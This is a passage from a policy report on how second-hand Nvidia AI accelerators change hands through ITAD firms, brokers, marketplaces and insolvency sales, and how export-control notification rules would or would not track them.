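Few companies could have used the whole eBay cluster. An A100 module draws up to 400 watts, so the accelerators alone would need about 3.8 megawatts, and a company with that much spare power might prefer to use it for newer chips. If Core 4 found buyers, there may well have been several, each taking a few racks.

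### The previous owner and the missing buyer

According to Soha, Core 4 described the racks as still in working order and coming from a large-scale cloud. Clubic calls the previous owner a hyperscaler, meaning one of the largest cloud companies, and supposes that it had moved to newer hardware. A Russian report, *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD* (2026), says it is unclear where the cluster stood or how long it ran. Based on the A100's launch date, it ran for at most about six and a half years.

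It is just as unclear how the offer ended. Soha reports that Core 4 closed the listing because the hardware was no longer available, and that the eBay page doesn't confirm a sale. PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet*, from Hungary, says the listing expired and leaves open whether someone bought the cluster or Core 4 will list it again. Tom's Hardware had earlier counted 11 people watching the listing and one with the cluster in their cart. Both actions are free, so this is weak evidence of a serious buyer.

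Core 4 may also have sold the racks outside eBay. In a forum post, *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (Core 4 Solutions, 2024), a company salesperson wrote that much of its stock is on eBay but that he could often offer a better price to people who contacted him directly. Both sides of a $59.7 million sale would have good reason to avoid eBay's fees.

It is also unclear whether Core 4 owned the racks. Core 4 Solutions' *Meet Core 4* gives the company's annual revenue as tens of millions of dollars, so buying the cluster at even half the asking price could have used most of a year's revenue. Core 4 may have had a financial backer or a buyer already in mind, but the cloud company may also have kept ownership of the racks and used Core 4 to find a buyer.

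### Buying outright and selling on commission

In an outright purchase, the ITAD firm pays the owner, takes ownership and resells at its own risk. Core 4 Solutions advertises this model in *Simply Recapture Your IT Hardware Investment Dollars*. Under its offer, the owner only has to load the old equipment on a pallet and wrap it. Core 4 then pays for the shipping, evaluates the equipment in its workshop and sends the owner a check.

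Other firms quote a price before collecting the equipment. In *Sell Your Used NVIDIA GPUs For Top Dollar*, exIT Technologies promises a quote within two business days of receiving an equipment list. The quote is valid for one week, which protects exIT if prices fall while the owner decides. The Danish firm EPOKA says in *Your GPU Infrastructure Has More Residual Value Than You Think* that it makes an itemised offer before collection and sends a settlement report with the payment. Its customers can choose a plain buyback or a full service that includes wiping, an equipment audit and recycling documents.

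When a firm sells on commission, the owner keeps the hardware until the firm finds a buyer. The buyer pays either the firm, which deducts its commission and passes on the rest, or the owner, who then pays the firm. Suppose a dealer buys a cluster for $40 million and resells it for $50 million. It makes $10 million before costs, but would have lost money if prices had fallen by a quarter before the resale. With a 5% commission on the same sale, it would make $2.5 million without risking the $40 million. The owner takes the price risk and waits longer for the money, but receives more if the sale goes well.

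If nobody wants the hardware, its owner may have to pay someone to take it away. EPOKA recycles such equipment at no extra cost after removing the usable parts. Core 4 also breaks down machines that are too old or too badly damaged to reuse.

Ownership changes twice when a reseller buys the GPUs and resells them, but only once when it sells them on commission. In a commission sale, the reseller never appears in the chain of ownership, although it may know more about the buyer than the old owner does.

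### Wiping and testing

exIT erases the drives and removes any security keys left on the small controller that manages the server. Core 4 wipes or shreds hard drives, whichever the customer prefers. The accelerators keep no data, so customers have little privacy reason to destroy a working A100, even if they insist on destroying every drive from the same server.

exIT's tests check that a GPU starts, that its connection to the server runs at full speed, and that its memory and cooling hold up under load. The staff also look for heat damage and bent circuit boards. Core 4 tests hardware when it arrives and again before shipping. These tests are a convenient time to record serial numbers, since a running accelerator reports its own serial number to the server's software. A dealer who passes on sealed racks without starting them would have to get the numbers from the old owner.

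### The records, and where they stop

| Record | Who has it | Does it identify each GPU? | How far it follows the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment list for the quote | old owner and ITAD firm | yes, if it includes serial numbers | to the ITAD firm |
| Custody record of the collection | old owner and ITAD firm | depends on the firm | usually to the ITAD firm |
| Certificate of data destruction | old owner | usually covers only the drives | doesn't follow the chip |
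| Invoice for the resale | dealer and its buyer | model and quantity, perhaps serial numbers | to the first buyer |
| Warranty record | dealer and its buyer | probably, so that the dealer can recognise a returned unit | to the first buyer |
| Recycling-chain registration | the body that oversees the standard | no, it lists companies | depends on the standard's scope |
| Serial number on the GPU | whoever has the GPU | yes | to every later owner |

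Only the number on the hardware reliably reaches the second and third users, while the records that explain it stay with earlier owners and dealers.

Some firms keep thorough lists. exIT asks for serial numbers when an owner first requests a quote, and its staff record them again when they take the servers out of the racks. Vibrant, a competitor of Core 4 in Minnesota, promises in *Retire IT Assets Securely. Recycle Them Responsibly* to document every serial number. EPOKA issues a certificate with serial numbers for every device it processes, though "device" could mean a server rather than each of its eight accelerators.

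These lists are for the old owner, and the buyer's name is in the dealer's sales files. An investigator who finds one of the A100s in another country would have to work out which dealer to ask, and could match its serial number to a buyer only if that dealer had linked serial numbers to invoices.

### What the R2v3 standard tracks

R2v3 is the current version of a voluntary standard for companies that repair, resell or recycle electronics. Sustainable Electronics Recycling International oversees it, and outside auditors inspect companies that want certification. exIT and Vibrant are certified. Core 4 names no recycling certification on its disposal page and refers only to "current downstream processing standards" on its home page.

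The standard has core requirements for every certified site and separate appendices for particular kinds of work, such as testing and reselling phones or shredding scrap. By May 2022, only 20% of R2v3 sites were certified for both reuse and recycling, according to the trade publication Resource Recycling (2022). A certified firm that resells servers may therefore send its scrap to another company, and the standard's tracking rules cover that transfer.

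SERI's *Transparency vs. Downstream Vendor Qualifications* sets out the two ways to comply. A company can track the material through every company in the downstream recycling chain to its end point, or it can register its part of the chain with SERI and stop tracking at the first R2v3-certified company. SERI's *Downstream Recycling Chain Registration* (2021) requires the name and location of each company that receives each type of output, so the registration identifies companies but not individual machines.

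Both options apply to the standard's "R2 Controlled Streams". The guidance describes recycling, which fits a broken server going to a smelter better than a tested A100 going to a university. exIT likewise promises downstream reports for "non-resale gear". The tracking therefore probably ends when a dealer sells a working accelerator for further use. Even if working accelerators were covered, a registered company could stop tracking at the first certified buyer. R2v3 mainly exists to keep hazardous waste out of the wrong places, so it tracks equipment most closely once it is no longer useful, but export enforcement needs the closest tracking while the equipment still works.

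The registry is still a precedent for a notification rule. Resource Recycling (2020) reports that the drafters struggled to reconcile the transparency needed to check compliance with companies' wish to keep their business partners secret. Under their compromise, companies that register can skip some checks on later companies in the chain, and SERI keeps the information secure. SERI also requires companies to register changes before they ship, so certified recyclers already have to give a form of advance notice.

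The precedent also shows how such a duty can go wrong. SERI's *Register Your Downstream* warns that SERI doesn't verify or approve what companies register. In Recycling Today's *SERI issues reminder on downstream audit process*, SERI describes a common misunderstanding in which companies check their downstream partners but omit the transparency step. These companies make this mistake even though they volunteered for audits and pay to keep a certificate.

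### How large cloud companies dispose of accelerators

A large cloud company can move old accelerators to less demanding work, sell them, or scrap them. The disposal trade treats resale as an ordinary option. exIT has a category for "hyperscaler/cloud pulls", meaning hardware taken out of large clouds, though it evaluates these case by case. One likely reason is that large clouds often order equipment that doesn't fit an ordinary server room. The servers in Core 4's 240-GPU cluster, whoever owned it before, need liquid cooling and a special rack that supplies power at 48 volts, so a buyer with standard racks would have to rebuild much of the installation.

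Processors from large clouds also seem to reach eBay. TechRadar's *Mysterious 88-core AMD CPU surfaces on eBay* describes server processors, not accelerators, and the writer infers from their unusual number of cores that they were a custom order for a hyperscaler. Core 4's statement about its 300 racks is more direct evidence, but Core 4 benefits from a reputable source for the hardware, and it doesn't name the company.

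Owners have a financial reason to resell. Tom's Hardware estimated that shredding the cluster's A100s would have destroyed $24 million of usable equipment. The data on the drives could have been dealt with separately. A cloud company might still scrap accelerators to avoid supplying a competitor or being embarrassed if its old chips turned up in China. EPOKA, which profits when owners take its advice, recommends selling 6 to 12 months before a new generation becomes widely available, when resale prices are still high. If large clouds do this, used accelerators will reach dealers in large batches before each new generation.

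### What each rule would have recorded

The listing ended without a confirmed sale, so the notices each rule would have required depend on what happened next. An offer on eBay would trigger none of the three rules, because the chips haven't changed hands.

| What may have happened | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 4 bought the racks and sold them to a US company | no notice | Core 4's sale, and its purchase in the stricter version | both sales |
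| Core 4 bought the racks and exported them to a foreign buyer | Core 4's export | Core 4's sale, and its purchase in the stricter version | both sales |
| The cloud company kept ownership and sold to a US company through Core 4 | no notice | no notice, unless the rule names commission sellers or the buyer is a dealer that must report purchases | the cloud company's sale |
| Core 4 bought the racks and still has them | no notice | Core 4's purchase, in the stricter version | the cloud company's sale |
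| The cloud company kept the racks and withdrew the offer | no notice | no notice | no notice |

The export-only rule does worst, even though the cluster is so powerful. At 4,992 TPP each, 9,600 A100s total about 47.9 million TPP, as much as roughly 3,000 H100 modules and four times the limit that BIS set in November for a foreign data center's service to Chinese and certain other companies. Under this rule, the whole cluster could be sold twice inside the United States without a notice. Soha reports that the free delivery was to an American address, so a foreign buyer could also have collected the racks at a warehouse in Minnesota and shipped them abroad itself. That buyer would then have had to report the export, while Core 4, the company easiest for BIS to reach, would not have had to report anything.

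A dealer-only rule fits Core 4 well. The company claims more than 65 employees, a 42,000-square-foot workshop and a team for AI and cloud hardware, so it is plainly a regular dealer. It also claims customers in 194 countries, which is nearly every country in the world. That sounds more like marketing than a count of shipments, but exports are clearly part of its business. The rule could still miss this sale if Core 4 is selling on commission and the rule exempts sales in which the dealer never owns the goods. Large lots would be the most likely to escape under such an exemption, because a mid-sized dealer can least afford to buy them.

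Under an every-transfer rule, the cloud company would have to report the sale too. This would be relatively easy, since a company with thousands of identical servers needs an inventory system to run them and could probably export the serial numbers from it. The company is hard to classify under a dealer-only rule because selling hardware isn't its business, but it may retire equipment every few months and sell far more of it than most dealers do. The rule could count any company that sells more than a set number of accelerators a year as a dealer.

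Notice before the sale would be more useful for this cluster than for most, because BIS could send someone to count the 300 racks in one place before they went to several buyers. But a dealer who had to wait before each sale would risk a fall in prices and would offer owners less. Under the existing procedure for weaker chips, an exporter waits 25 days for an answer, while exIT's quotes are good for seven. Requiring advance notice for very large lots and later notice for the rest would limit the cost to dealers.

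A useful notice of a sale by Core 4 would have named the cloud company and given the date of the sale and the serial number and buyer of each of the 9,600 GPUs. The public offer gave the model, quantity and price, but did not name the cloud company. Core 4's files may well contain the names and some of the serial numbers, but BIS would have to know that Core 4 had handled a particular chip before it could ask for them. Press coverage links Core 4 to this cluster, but someone who later finds a single A100 without its rack could not connect it to the cluster unless Core 4 or the cloud company had kept the serial numbers.

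## Brokers and the surplus of B300 chips in November 2026

Many brokers, unlike Core 4, have no workshop or staff to test servers. A hardware broker earns money by knowing who wants to sell accelerators and who wants to buy them, and can arrange a sale worth millions without touching the goods. In November 2026 the president of one marketplace reported that sellers, none of whom has come forward, were offering thousands of B300s. He linked the offers to a new American rule on data centers that serve Chinese customers.

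### How a brokered deal runs

Suppose a data center operator wants to sell 20 B300 servers for $500,000 each, a little below the median asking price for new ones. A broker knows a neocloud that might pay the $10 million. The order of the steps varies, but a typical deal runs like this:

1. Offer. The broker sends out a short description with the model, quantity, condition, location, price and lead time, which is the wait until delivery. It usually leaves out the seller's name, so that the buyer can't go straight to the seller and avoid the commission.
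2. Proof of funds. The buyer shows that it can pay, for example with a letter from its bank. Brokers want this early because many people who ask about large lots don't have the money and hope to find a customer of their own.
3. Deposit. The buyer pays perhaps 10%, or $1 million, and the seller stops offering the servers to others. A neutral escrow agent may hold the money until both sides have met the agreed conditions.
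4. Inspection. The buyer's technician visits the warehouse or logs in to the running machines, compares the serial numbers with the seller's list, and tests the GPUs.
5. Shipment. A carrier collects the servers. The contract fixes who insures them on the way and at what point the buyer becomes the owner.
6. Payment. The buyer pays the remaining $9 million, either before the truck leaves or on delivery, and the broker collects its commission.

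A notification rule would have to define which step in a sale counts as the transfer. A notice due at the deposit would come before the buyer had checked the serial numbers, and one due after payment might come when the servers were already in another country.

An offer often passes through several brokers, each of whom knows only the people they deal with directly. The same 20 servers can then appear on several lists at different prices, so the number of offers is a poor measure of how much hardware is for sale.

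### Brokers that buy and brokers that introduce

Brokers, like ITAD firms, can either buy the hardware and resell it or work on commission. In the example, a broker could earn $200,000 by paying the operator $9.8 million and charging the neocloud $10 million, or by introducing the two companies for a 2% commission. A broker that buys the servers is a dealer even if it owns them for only a few hours, and its invoices name both the old owner and the new one. A broker that only introduces the companies may have no records of the sale beyond a commission agreement and some emails.

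A dealer-only rule would require notices from brokers that buy servers and resell them, but not from brokers that introduce buyers to sellers for a commission, even though they know just as much about the buyer. A broker that didn't want to report could switch to commissions at little cost, and would no longer risk being left with unsold servers. The drafters could prevent this by also covering anyone who arranges a sale for a fee, as the June version of the Chip Security Act would for exports, but BIS would then receive several notices about some sales.

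### Nodestream and Compute Exchange

Two American companies opened marketplaces for accelerators in the summer of 2026. Both describe their marketplaces as more orderly than the usual trading by phone between brokers. Most of what follows comes from their press releases.

Nodestream is a division of Blockware, a computing company founded in 2017. On 19 August it launched what it calls an over-the-counter venue, where buyers and sellers agree on each deal privately rather than on a public exchange. Its listings for B300, B200, H100 and A100 systems give the unit price, quantity, seller's location, lead time, minimum order and deposit terms. If nothing suits a buyer, Nodestream's staff look for the hardware among their suppliers. The company claims that the trading desk behind the marketplace had already closed $330 million in hardware deals (Nodestream, 2026).

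Nodestream says that every party must pass checks on business identity, money laundering, export controls and proof of funds, and that it verifies the hardware's origin down to serial numbers. If it keeps the serial numbers with the buyer's name, it has the record an investigator would most want. In its announcement, Nodestream doesn't say how long it keeps these records or whether it also checks the buyer's customers, which sellers to foreign data centers have had to do since November.

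Compute Exchange (2026) opened its hardware marketplace on 17 July. It matches buyers' requests with suppliers and helps with shipping and the transaction. It calls itself "market-neutral", so it presumably doesn't trade on its own account. It reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, and a request at the top of that range would be larger than Core 4's entire cluster. But requests are free to make, and the company doesn't say how many led to a sale.

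Compute Exchange's main safeguard is a test called SiliconMark, which lets the buyer assess the GPUs' quality and condition before completing the purchase. The company describes the test as independent. According to SiliconANGLE, Compute Exchange's chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which sells GPU price data, and SiliconMark appears to be a Silicon Data product. If so, the test is independent of the seller but not of the marketplace. The test shows whether the hardware works, but an export official would want to know who the buyer is.

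| | Nodestream | Compute Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| How a deal starts | buyer picks a listing, or staff search for the hardware | buyer submits a request, and the company finds a supplier |
| Hardware | B300, B200, H100 and A100 systems, from manufacturers and second-hand | used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s |
| Announced checks on the buyer | identity, money laundering, export controls, proof of funds | none |
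| Announced checks on the hardware | origin, down to serial numbers | test of quality and condition |
| Likely role | dealer in new hardware, and perhaps an introducer for second-hand lots | introducer |

The last row is partly guesswork. Nodestream is an authorised reseller for Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers, and a reseller normally buys what it sells. But Nodestream also calls itself a broker and lists second-hand hardware from other suppliers. It is unclear whether Nodestream or the supplier invoices the buyer for that hardware, so a dealer-only rule might cover some of Nodestream's sales and miss others. Compute Exchange would probably owe no notices unless the rule explicitly covered introducers.

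If a rule did name brokers, the burden would probably be small for a company like Nodestream, which already collects the buyer's identity and the serial numbers before a deal and could send both to BIS. The smaller brokers it competes with might find this harder. Nodestream describes them as unpredictable and lacking quick identity checks, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

### The trade that the November rule aimed at

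The surplus of B300s began with a gap in the older controls. Since October 2023, a control has covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the control's wording didn't expressly mention renting. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best accelerators, but it seemed they could rent time on them abroad. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything to its customer.

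Data centers in Southeast Asia met the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The National Law Review supposes that smugglers took some of those chips to China, but sees little reason for most owners to smuggle chips while renting them out appeared to be lawful. The United States had begun to object to particular customers. Hindustan Times reports that in July 2026 it accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand.

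### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while BIS collects comments (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual, since BIS normally drafts its own rules.

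Two of its controls affect resale. One requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data center in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the center gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides these applications case by case. The other is a new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three more countries, which applies regardless of what the buyer plans to do. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45.

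The 12 million TPP limit is low for B300s. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China* gives the chip's speed as 14 petaflops (14,000 trillion operations a second) on 4-bit numbers. If that speed doesn't depend on skipping zeros, the chip's TPP is 14,000 × 4 = 56,000, nearly 12 times the export threshold. A data center would pass the limit by renting 27 eight-GPU servers to Chinese customers, and it might have bought many times that number.

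Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to a center whose application is still pending then. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out keep the old terms if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December. A server for Malaysia that was still in a warehouse on 19 November doesn't qualify.

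A second-hand sale between two Malaysian companies is an in-country transfer, just as a first sale is, though the rule's summary doesn't mention resale. If a data center later starts renting to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator "or other party making the transfer" needs a licence. A broker who only introduces two companies doesn't clearly fall into any of those groups. The law firm Morrison Foerster says suppliers can't avoid the data center control by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

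The duty to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers also conflicts with the way brokers work, because a seller can't ask a buyer whose name the broker is withholding. The broker can reveal the name earlier and risk losing its commission, or collect the information itself and pass it to the seller, which gives it some of a dealer's duties.

### The reports of thousands of B300s

On 25 November, nine days after the announcement, Kai Nicol-Schwarz of CNBC reported, citing three people, that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs. He named only one of the three, Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI infrastructure. Duhamel said the rule had caused the surge, and that one seller had told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. He and one of the unnamed people said companies had discussed deals for thousands of B300s since the announcement.

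In Stan's account of the CNBC report, Duhamel and one other person blamed the rule for the surge, while the Hindustan Times account attributes that view to all three. The two unnamed people also said the chips appeared to have been meant for data centers that would rent them to Chinese companies. Nvidia declined to comment, and BIS did not immediately respond.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000 chips, or 250 servers. At the median asking price for new servers, they would be worth about $136 million. The chips' combined TPP would be 112 million, more than twice that of Core 4's 9,600 A100s.

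The evidence for a surplus is decent, but there isn't much of it. GPU Mart's president profits when people hear that B300s are available, and he speaks for only one marketplace. The claim that the rule caused the surplus rests partly on one seller's remark, reported third-hand. But the timing fits, and Stan reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would leave some orders without a destination.

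The hourly rent of a B300 also fell about 7%, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited by Mint from Liquid Compute, a company that tracks rental prices. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that operators in Asia who had lost Chinese customers were trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans. But the index figures cover three weeks before the announcement as well as the week after it, so the rule may explain only part of the fall.

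Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting head, told investors on 17 November that demand still far exceeded supply. There can be a surplus even so, because a neocloud in Texas may be waiting months for B300s while a warehouse in Malaysia has hundreds that its owner can't use as planned, and a broker is needed to connect them.

### What nobody has established

Nobody has named the sellers. They may be data center operators, server makers whose customers cancelled, or middlemen who bought stock to resell. They have a strong reason to stay anonymous. Holland & Knight explain that BIS reads its 2023 control broadly, so that it also covers chips sent to a foreign data center where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. A seller who admits that its B300s were for such a customer may be admitting to a violation. The same risk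 would discourage it from filing a notice that explained where the chips came from.

No one has identified a final buyer. Mint found no confirmed buyers for the surplus, and CNBC's sources described offers and discussions but no completed sales. The number sold could be zero or several thousand. The number for sale is also uncertain because brokers pass offers to one another, so three people who each hear of 1,000 chips may have heard of the same 1,000.

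It is also unclear whether these chips were ever used. The Standard dates the first B300 shipments to September 2025, so the oldest had been in use for at most about 14 months. Mint writes of data centers that "planned to rent" the chips to Chinese companies, which suggests that many were never installed. The speed of the offers suggests the same, since an operator with working servers would have less reason to sell quickly. It has until February to get a licence and can look for other tenants in the meantime. Still, some of the chips may be in use, because an owner can offer a cluster for sale while it is running.

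A notification rule that applied only to "used" accelerators could miss much of the B300 surplus, because a B300 still in its box is new hardware even if its second owner is selling it to a third. A rule triggered by a change of owner would apply regardless of the hardware's condition.

### The surplus under each rule

Suppose an operator in Malaysia sells 1,000 surplus B300s, or 125 servers, and a broker introduces the buyer without owning the chips. The last row of the table covers a server maker that still has stock in the United States from a cancelled order.

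| Sale | What BIS learns under current law | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to another Malaysian company | the seller's licence application | seller's notice | no notice | seller's notice |
| to a Japanese company that ships them to Japan | normally nothing | seller's notice | no notice | seller's notice |
| to a US company that keeps them in Malaysia | monthly reports | seller's notice | no notice | seller's notice |
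| to a US company that ships them to Texas | nothing | seller's notice, unless the buyer becomes the owner only on arrival | no notice, unless the buyer is a dealer that must report purchases | seller's notice |
| from a server maker in California to a US cloud company | nothing | no notice | server maker's notice | server maker's notice |

### Sales made abroad

For sales abroad, the export-only and every-transfer rules would produce the same notices. BIS would learn little from either rule about a sale between two Malaysian companies, because the November rule already requires a licence for it and the application names the buyer. It would learn more about a sale from Malaysia to Japan, which it would normally not hear about, although the seller would have to tell the Malaysian authorities about the shipment.

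Lawyers disagree about who files the monthly reports when a US company keeps the chips in Malaysia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the American recipient. A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster put it on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which here would be the Malaysian operator. The second reading seems more likely to be right, since the two firms reached it separately and A&O Shearman cites the new section that contains the duty. If it is right, a foreign company selling surplus servers already has to report to BIS, at least for this kind of buyer.

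The dealer-only rule would not cover the sales abroad unless a dealer bought the servers along the way. The operator's business is renting out computing power, so it is a one-off seller, and the broker never owns the chips. Any dealer that did buy the servers would probably be a foreign company that BIS would struggle to fine.

BIS has more influence over an operator that will want Nvidia's next generation of chips than over one that is leaving the business because all its customers were Chinese.

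### Sales to a US buyer

A buyer who ships chips from Malaysia to Texas needs no export licence, because bringing goods into the United States is neither an export nor a reexport. American customs officers see an import declaration, which normally lists no serial numbers. An export-only rule would apply if the Malaysian operator transferred ownership in Malaysia, because the chips would then change hands in a foreign country. But if the contract transferred ownership only when the servers arrived in Texas, the sale would arguably be outside the rule. The drafters could avoid this by basing the rule on where the chips are when the parties sign.

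A duty on the buyer would be easier to enforce. BIS can inspect and fine a company in Texas, and the buyer has the servers and can read their serial numbers. A dealer-only rule that covers purchases would impose this duty if the buyer were a reseller. An every-transfer rule would also impose it on a neocloud, provided the rule bound buyers as well as sellers.

If the chips never left the United States, which rules require a notice depends on who sells them. A server maker whose Malaysian customer cancelled is a dealer, so a dealer-only rule would require a notice when it sold the machines to someone else. An American company that had bought the servers to install abroad and now sold them directly to a neocloud would be a one-off seller, so only the every-transfer rule would require a notice. An export-only rule would cover neither sale, although both sellers had intended the chips for another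 country a few weeks earlier.

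## Failed startups and crypto miners selling their hardware

The sellers of surplus B300s have stayed anonymous, but a company that goes bankrupt in the United States can't, because the court publishes its name, its debts and the terms on which it sells its main assets. Publicly traded crypto miners also have to report large equipment sales to shareholders. Both leave better financial records than a private seller, but those records seldom identify the chips.

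Many failed AI startups have no accelerators to sell, because they rented computing power from a cloud company. The exceptions are startups that bought their own servers, and neoclouds, whose main asset is their GPUs. It is unclear how many of either have failed. *Creativemass*, from the bankruptcy analysis site ElevenFlo, reports that 966 venture-backed startups shut down in 2024, but that figure covers every industry.

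### Ways to sell a failed company's hardware

Bankruptcy court sales leave the fullest record. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the company's managers usually stay in charge and can sell its assets with a judge's approval. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells everything. Section 363 lets the judge approve a sale free of lenders' claims on the property, which makes buyers more willing to bid. The company often signs up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum for an auction.

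The bankruptcy of Poolin, a crypto mining company, shows how much the public can learn about a bankruptcy sale. Poolin filed for Chapter 11 in July 2026 after closing its operations at two sites in Texas. The Block's *Hut 8 wins bidding for Poolin's Texas data centers* (2026) reports that the opening bids came to $52 million and that Hut 8, a former Bitcoin miner, won with $140 million. Bondoro's *Poolin Technology PTE. Ltd*, a summary of the court papers, names the backup bidders and the two Hut 8 affiliates that are the legal buyers. One backup bidder was acting for an AI infrastructure company, which suggests that bidders wanted the sites for their power supply.

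Much less is on record about the equipment Poolin's companies sold before the bankruptcy. TheEnergyMag's *Poolin Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale* (2026) cites unaudited records showing losses of about $8.8 million on equipment sales over three fiscal years. The price, the number of machines and the buyer can't be determined from a loss alone. A failing neocloud could likewise sell half its accelerators to raise cash, then file for bankruptcy and give details only about the sale of the rest.

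Even in a bankruptcy sale, the seller can describe the property loosely. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California uses a sale notice with lines for a description of the property, the terms, the price and the deadline for objections. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Connecticut (2026) posted a notice in March in which a trustee offered "substantially all" of the debtors' non-exempt assets and referred readers to an exhibit.

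The sale contract can be more specific. Bondoro's *Ample* summarises the sale of a startup that developed battery-swapping stations for electric cars. The contract's schedule of physical assets includes the servers holding the company's intellectual property. A schedule like this could easily list every accelerator's serial number, but the seller has little reason to do so unless the buyer or a lender asks.

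A company can also avoid bankruptcy court through an assignment for the benefit of creditors. It transfers all its property to an assignee, usually a firm that specialises in liquidation, which sells it and divides the money among the creditors. State law governs the process, and a court supervises the assignee in Delaware but normally not in California. Creditors receive a notice, but the public may see nothing unless the assignee advertises an auction.

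If a borrower defaults on a secured loan, the lender can repossess the hardware and sell it. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations, allows this without a court order if the lender avoids a confrontation. The lender must notify the borrower and certain other creditors before it sells. It must advertise a public auction, but it can sell privately without advertising. DailyDAC, a site that publishes sale notices from trustees, assignees and lenders, states that many distressed sales aren't widely advertised, though it benefits from this impression because it sells subscriptions to information about such deals.

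A failed startup's hardware sales are hardest to see when the company winds down privately. The directors sell what they can, pay the debts and dissolve the company. The state receives a certificate of dissolution, which doesn't list what the company owned. If a startup sells its one H100 server to a dealer a week before it dissolves, the only record of the sale may be an invoice.

| Method | Who sells | What becomes public |
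|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy sale | the company or a trustee, with court approval | seller, buyer, price, dates and a general description of the property |
| Assignment for the benefit of creditors | the assignee | depends on the state, sometimes only an auction notice |
| Repossession | the lender | an earlier filing about the loan, and an advertisement if there is a public auction |
| Private wind-down | the company | usually only the dissolution |

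### The nearest documented sales

It is hard to find an insolvency sale of accelerators with a public record of the model, quantity, seller, buyer, price and date. The nearest full record is for a sale of Bitcoin mining machines. CoinDesk's *Bankrupt Crypto Lender BlockFi Given Go-Ahead for Sale* (2023) reports that in March 2023 a New Jersey court let BlockFi sell nearly 6,400 mining rigs for $4.7 million, or roughly $730 each. The buyer was U.S. Farms & Mining Opportunity Fund.

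If BlockFi had sold 6,400 A100s, BIS could have learned from the court file who bought them, which it can't do for the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay. But if one of BlockFi's A100s had later turned up in Hong Kong, a record of the quantity and price would not have been enough to trace it to that sale.

The 2022 bankruptcy auction of Artesian Builds, a company that assembled gaming computers, included 360 processors, 346 motherboards and 59 graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Thousands of PC parts go up for auction*. The auction grouped the parts by location into two lots and required each new bid to be at least $5,000 higher than the last. PC Gamer expected this to exclude most private buyers and attract other computer builders. Similarly, dealers often buy a failed company's servers because creditors want one quick sale.

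As reported by PC Gamer, the auction notice gives the number of cards but does not identify them. A failed neocloud's court papers would probably be more precise about models, because accelerators would be its most valuable property and creditors would want to know their value. But an entry such as "800 H100 modules in 100 servers" would be precise enough for an appraisal, and it does not identify individual modules.

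### Loans secured on GPUs

Neoclouds often borrow to buy accelerators and pledge the hardware as collateral. Suppose one borrows $60 million against servers worth $100 million and agrees to keep the loan at or below 75% of their value. If used prices fall by a quarter, the servers are worth $75 million and the loan is 80% of their value. The neocloud has broken the agreement, even if it has made every payment on time, and the lender may be able to demand repayment.

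The Compute Law Blog, a weak source because it is unsigned, describes how such a default could spread. A neocloud whose hardware has lost value could stop paying rent on its data center, which would leave the data center's owner short of money to pay its own lenders. H100 rental prices have risen in 2026, so lenders have less reason to seize H100s than they did a year ago.

To protect its claim against other creditors, the lender files a financing statement, known as a UCC-1, usually with the state where the borrower is incorporated. Anyone can search for it under the borrower's name. It must name the borrower and the lender and indicate the collateral, for which "all assets" is sufficient. The law doesn't require serial numbers for servers, and a lender has a reason to leave them out, because a replacement GPU or one whose number was mistyped might fall outside the description, which would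 weaken the claim.

The lender probably has a more detailed list in its files, since it needs to know what it could seize. A borrower listed on a US stock exchange may have to publish an important loan agreement, but it can usually leave out the attached schedules, where a list of GPUs would be.

An investigator who already suspects a particular neocloud can use the UCC-1 to find its lender and ask for that list, but one who has only an H100 and its serial number can't search the filings. The UCC-1 names the borrower and isn't updated automatically when the hardware changes owners, so a later owner may never appear in any filing. The lender's claim may still follow a server that the borrower sold without permission, so a careful dealer searches the filings before buying from a struggling company.

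Under a notification rule, lenders could send BIS the serial numbers of GPUs when they made a loan, without making the lists public. BIS would then know what a failed neocloud had owned, even if nobody was left at the company to ask. This would cover only hardware pledged as collateral, and it would identify the owner before a sale but not the buyer.

### What Ethereum's change released

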